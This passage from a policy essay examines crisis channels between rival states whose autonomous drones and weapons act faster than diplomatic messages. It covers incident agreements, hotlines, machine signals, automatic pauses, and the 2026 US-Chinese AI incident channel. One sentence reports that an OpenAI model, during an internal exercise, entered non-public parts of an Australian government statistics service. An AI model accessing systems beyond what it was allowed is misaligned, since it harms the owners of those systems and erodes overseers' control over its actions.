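Leaders may also keep some decisions away from machines to have this time. Harvard University's Belfer Center expects senior American officials to limit autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. A nuclear-armed state that fears losing its forces within the hour is under pressure to act before it receives an explanation. It has more time if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues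 that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on this ability to strike back.

The argument for a late message fails if leaders have delegated retaliation in advance. Suppose B has authorised a missile battery to destroy A's drone base automatically if B loses five drones within a minute. If B loses one every ten seconds, the battery fires 40 seconds after the first loss. A's 30-minute message arrives more than 29 minutes after that, when the conflict has spread from drones to a base full of people. If A has a similar rule, its reply could be on the way before either leader has heard about the first drone.

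Delegation to allies and local forces could have a similar effect. Kempkey and colleagues argue that during the Cold War, the great powers had some ability to restrain the smaller states they armed, and that autonomous systems and shorter decision times could remove that ability. A great power's promise would then come too late to stop its ally's weapons.

Leaders might not know they have delegated the decision. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" thought a person would make the final choice, but the batteries were already set to fire automatically. A defence minister in B who tells missile crews to get ready while the government waits for A's explanation could make the same mistake.

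## Proposals to fit crisis channels to autonomous systems

A message between capitals may take half an hour, while a drone can fire within seconds. Proposals to narrow that gap would either remove steps from sending the message or delay the weapons' response. The closest rival governments have come to adopting one is a US–Chinese channel for AI incidents, and no public information shows that it covers weapons.

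### An agreement on incidents between machines

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American researchers on military technology, have proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement.

The navies of States A and B would do most of the work before any encounter, by agreeing how close their uncrewed platforms may come to each other, which way they turn, and what they do when a control link fails. After a clash, A would send B a report through its naval attaché. The two navies could agree in advance that the report would cover whether anyone ordered the shot, whether the drone kept to the agreed rules, and whether A's other drones are still flying with the same software. A could probably answer the first point within an hour and the second some weeks later.

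Such an agreement would be easier to apply if it covered every uncrewed platform. B can't see whether software or a remote pilot turned A's drone. If the rules applied only to autonomous systems, A could answer any complaint by saying a person was flying the drone.

B can't inspect A's software either, but it can watch what the drones do. If B's radar crews record 300 encounters without a breach, B can be about 95 percent confident that A's drones break the rules in fewer than one encounter in 100, provided the encounters are alike and independent. That confidence lasts until A changes the software. A would have to tell B about each change that affects the rules, and it may not want to reveal how often it has to fix the software. A could also load different settings in a crisis, and B couldn't find that out by watching routine patrols, however many it saw.

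### Text messages that need no reply

Ruhl argued in Lawfare in 2024 for a US–Chinese AI hotline, soon after officials from the two countries met in Geneva to discuss AI. The hotline would carry text, and the recipient could acknowledge a message without formally replying. According to Freeman and McFarland, Ruhl also argues that a text-only link is easier to protect against physical damage during a war.

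"Acknowledged" can mean several things, and a well-designed channel would distinguish between them. Suppose A tells B at 09:14 that one of A's drones has lost its control link.

| What A receives | When | What A then knows |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic receipt | 09:14 | B's terminal works |
| "Read", from the duty officer | 09:16 | A person has seen the message |
| "Passed to the commander" | 09:20 | Someone who controls forces has it |
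| Formal reply | Hours later, or never | What B's government thinks |

The most useful note for A is the one confirming that the message has reached a commander. B may be reluctant to send it, because doing so would prevent B from later claiming that its forces didn't know. A should not treat any of these notes as consent.

Acknowledgements also make silence more alarming. Once A is used to seeing "read" within two minutes, a ten-minute wait will look ominous, even if B's officer has only gone to find an interpreter. A should treat the delay like a failed line test and try the backup route.

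Two minutes is still long enough for 12 engagements at one every ten seconds. The text channel would mainly help leaders decide what to do after the drones have finished fighting.

### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology wants to build CATALINK, a network that would connect the leaders of several nuclear-armed states. It would carry short, simple messages even if ordinary networks failed. Its design would be open, so every participant could check it for hidden weaknesses.

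Connecting each pair of the nine nuclear-armed states separately would take 36 links. On a shared network, each state needs only its own connection, and a leader can send the same message to several governments at once. That would help when nobody knows whose drone fired. Suppose a third state, D, also patrols the strait, and an unmarked drone hits one of B's frigates. B could ask A and D at the same time whether the drone was theirs. If A denied responsibility, D would also see the denial and might have radar data that contradicts it.

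A leader may not want to admit a malfunction in front of several governments, so CATALINK would also need private messages. Someone with a stolen terminal could mislead every member at once. Membership is probably the hardest part. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and some governments might refuse to join a network with North Korea to avoid seeming to accept its arsenal. CATALINK would not make leaders decide faster, so it would be most useful in a long crisis with damaged cables and several countries involved.

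### Signals from machine to machine

Drones could also signal to each other. One would broadcast a short coded message, and the other side's software would respond in a way both governments had agreed on beforehand.

| Signal | What it means | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold" | I will not fire first for the next 60 seconds | Stop approaching and hold fire unless attacked |
| "Malfunction" | Nobody is in control of this drone | Keep clear and alert a person |
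| "Withdrawing" | I am turning back | Do not pursue |

An automated message is fast enough to affect the first exchange of fire. For example, suppose two drones are five kilometres apart and flying towards each other at 50 metres per second each, with weapons that reach two kilometres. A's drone sends "withdrawing" and begins a U-turn one second later. At a bank of 30 degrees, the turn takes about 28 seconds. If B's drone flies straight on, the two end up about 3.6 kilometres apart, out of range and heading the same way at the same speed. If A's drone had begun its turn only after a 20-second spoken warning, they would have ended up about 1.8 kilometres apart, within range.

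#### False signals

Digital signatures would stop most outsiders from forging a signal. One state might still capture one of the other's drones and copy its key, so each key should expire when the flight ends.

A drone can also send a false signal by mistake. If its navigation has failed, it may report that it is withdrawing while it flies towards B's coast. A faulty drone may also be unable to send "malfunction", because faulty software often doesn't detect its own fault. A could fit a small separate computer that compares the drone's position with its planned route and sends "malfunction" when the two differ.

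B must also decide what its drones should do when they receive no signal. Jamming can block a signal, and older drones may not have the equipment to send one. If B's software treats silence as hostile, the system could make those drones less safe than before.

#### Exploitation

A could order a drone to send a false "malfunction" message and keep approaching. If B's drone held its fire for 30 seconds, A's drone would get 1.5 kilometres closer. The laws of war forbid soldiers to kill by feigning surrender or wounds, but it is unclear whether that rule would cover a false malfunction message from a drone.

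B can limit the damage by making its restraint depend on what it sees A's drones do. A "withdrawing" signal could lapse if the drone has not turned within 30 seconds, and a "malfunction" signal could give no protection to a drone that crosses a second line nearer B's coast. One malfunction is believable, but if 20 of A's 40 drones report one in the same minute, B's software should stop relying on the signal and call a person.

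A has some reason to be honest, because one proven lie would endanger its drones the next time they really broke down. That reason is strong during routine patrols but weak just before a planned attack, when A no longer cares whether B will believe it next month. B would therefore trust the signals less as a crisis got worse, which is when an accident would be most dangerous.

#### Disclosure of capabilities

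B also learns from a "malfunction" signal that the drone is easy to seize. If B counts 12 such signals in 300 flights, it knows that about 4 percent of A's flights go wrong. If the signals cluster on days when B tests a jammer, B learns that the jammer works.

Ships that can't manoeuvre as the collision regulations require have long shown two red lights at night, whatever the cause. A drone could likewise send a "not under control" signal that doesn't specify whether the cause is a fault, a lost link or jamming.

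Any broadcast also gives away the sender's position. That matters little over a strait where both sides can see the drones on radar, but a stealthy drone would not broadcast. B would also have to let its weapons accept data from A, which hackers could exploit. Limiting the messages to a few fixed codes would reduce that risk.

### Automatic pauses

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, which gives people time to think. Weapons could have a similar rule. Suppose A and B both program their drones to retreat behind their own lines once two have been lost within a minute, and then to fire only at a drone that follows them. If one drone were lost every ten seconds, the fight would end after 20 seconds and two losses. Without the rule, the two sides could lose 80 drones in a little over 13 minutes.

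The pause has to last at least as long as a message takes, which is 30 minutes for the crisis message in the strait. But if the strait is 60 kilometres wide, an attacking drone flying at 50 metres per second could cross it in 20 minutes, before the pause ended. The pause therefore can't apply to coastal air defences, and it would have to end if a drone crossed a second line closer to shore.

Both sides would look for ways to exploit the rule. A might bring up fresh drones during the pause, so the agreement should bar new armed patrols until the pause ends. B might shoot down two of its own cheap drones to force A's patrol out of the strait. A higher threshold would make this more expensive but would also allow more fighting before the pause began.

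It would be safer to require a person's order before the drones return to their patrols. If they return when a timer runs out, officials who need 35 minutes will still be talking when a second battle begins. The drones should still break off without an order, because the link to headquarters may be down.

Unlike the other measures, a pause doesn't need an agreement. A could program its own drones to break off, and tell B afterwards what the drones had done. A might lose a few more drones as they turned away, but its leaders would have time to find out what had happened before sending any back.

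### The US–Chinese channel for AI incidents

On 20 September 2026, before Xi's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent had just met China's vice premier, He Lifeng. Chinese state media said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to Newsday's *Bessent* (2026).

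The American and Chinese governments both announced an AI communication channel at the end of the visit, in slightly different words. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. China's foreign ministry included it in a published list of eight results.

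| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" (SI) because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Taken literally, the term excludes the fairly simple software that steers many drones, so officials could disagree about whether a drone's mistake was an "SI incident."

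*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel therefore rests on two parallel statements. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, summed up the result as a promise to use the AI talks well and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That sounds more like concern about people misusing AI than about machines failing.

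#### What it seems to cover

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying that the two sides would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and that the wider talks would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that each government would report incidents involving its own models.

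This suggests that the channel is mainly for incidents involving the kind of advanced AI models that companies build. In June 2026, for example, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If a model did that to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might suspect American intelligence. Notifying Beijing quickly could help, and officials would probably have hours to do it.

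Neither government has said whether the channel covers weapons. China listed the planned memorandum on military crisis communication separately from the AI channel, so the memorandum seems the more natural place for rules about drones.

#### What is missing

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who will staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. They also have not announced a deadline for replies. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

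Staffing would matter a great deal in a clash between drones. If the US Treasury, which led the talks, staffed the channel, an official there would have to find someone at the Pentagon to answer a question about a weapon. A low threshold for reporting faults would bury serious warnings among hundreds of minor ones, while a high threshold would give officials an excuse to stay silent.

It is unclear whether AI officials held the November exchange as a separate meeting, and no such meeting has been publicly confirmed. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. The Korea Times had taken "by November" to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that meeting would advance the dialogue. According to Bessent, the presidents discussed military AI there, so the two governments may have counted that conversation as the exchange.

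In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum informed by the two countries' maritime safety talks. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks only partly support this. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, though officers were meeting again by 2026. A forum that can be suspended and later resumed is useful for writing rules, but neither side could count on it during a dispute.

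### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

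The public evidence for the understanding is mostly American. In October, Wang Yi said that AI's development should remain "under human control", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His statement fits Bessent's account, but he was speaking about AI in general, four weeks before the presidents met. Xi and President Joe Biden set a firmer precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments said so publicly. The 2026 understanding would cover far more decisions, but in much looser terms.

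Whether it would leave time for a call depends on the words "major" and "involved". Three cases from the strait show the difference.

| Case | Would the understanding apply? | Time for a call |
|---|---|---|
| B's drone fires back at A's drone | Probably not, because one shot is hardly a major action | None |
| B's battery destroys A's drone base automatically after five losses | Yes, if nobody approved the strike | Hours, if B's leaders now have to decide |
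| B's president signed an order for that strike a month earlier | Unclear, because a person was involved | None |

The understanding could do the most good in the case of the automatic battery. The drones could still shoot at each other, but a person would have to be involved before the fight led to an attack on a base full of people, and a message could reach that person in time. The understanding would change nothing if B could count an order signed a month earlier as human involvement, or if an officer had five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation.

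A more useful version would require a person to approve each major strike after the event that prompted it, and to wait a minimum time before approving it unless more attacks were arriving. A still could not check B's software for such a rule. B might also refuse to adopt the rule for weapons it feared losing in a first attack.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

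### Which proposals need the most consent

The proposals serve different purposes, so a government could adopt more than one. They also differ in how much agreement they require between rivals.

| Proposal | Main job | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Keep forces apart, and explain clashes afterwards | Detailed rules and regular meetings between navies |
| Text channel with acknowledgements | Explain | A staffed terminal and standing permission for duty officers |
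| CATALINK | Explain and bargain among several states | Membership and a shared design |
| Machine signals | Keep forces apart during an encounter | Shared codes, keys and joint tests, and trust that the other side will respond |
| Automatic pause | Stop the fighting long enough to explain | None for a one-sided pause, full agreement for a mutual one |
| US–Chinese AI incident channel | Give notice of incidents and explain them | A general promise exists, but the working rules are missing |
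| Human approval of major strikes | Leave time to explain and bargain | A shared definition of "major", and confidence without inspection |

The measures that act fastest tend to need the most preparation. Machine signals could work within a second, but engineers from two rival armed forces would first have to test them together. A text channel would require much less preparation by both governments, but it would not help during the first exchange of fire.

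A state that expects little cooperation should probably start with measures it can take alone. It can add a pause to its own drones, keep major strikes under human control and authorize its duty officer to send a basic message. If the other side later agrees to acknowledge such messages, these preparations become more valuable. Joint signals could come last, after the two sides have watched each other follow simpler rules for some time.

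### Whether safer channels encourage more risk

Chinese critics of American patrols compare hotlines to seatbelts for speeders, which encourage risk-taking by making it safer. The objection is stronger for drones. They put no crew at risk, so commanders may already be more willing to send them close to a rival's coast. If a pause would end any clash after two losses, a close approach becomes even less risky. A could even provoke B, lose two drones and rely on the pause to protect the other 38.

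The design of an agreement can address some of these problems. It could limit how many armed drones each side keeps in the strait at once, so that neither can use the added safety to fly more patrols. It could also require drones to stay farther back after each pause, for a week after the first and a month after the second. A side that kept provoking clashes would then lose the access it wanted. B might provoke clashes to keep A away, so the greater distance should apply to both.

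Limits like these also partly address Beijing's complaint that safety rules make American operations near China look legitimate. Washington would have to accept less freedom to patrol in return for more safety, which it has usually resisted. Without a trade of this kind, China has little reason to help make the patrols safer.

Freeman and McFarland doubt that Washington can rely on hotlines in a crisis, but they think the two countries should keep building ways to talk. They consider it too risky for either side to wait for a scare like the Cuban missile crisis, though some people believe that only such a scare would produce channels that both sides use. In 1962 the leaders had 13 days to find a way out, but with automatic retaliation on both sides, the next such crisis might leave far less time to learn from it.
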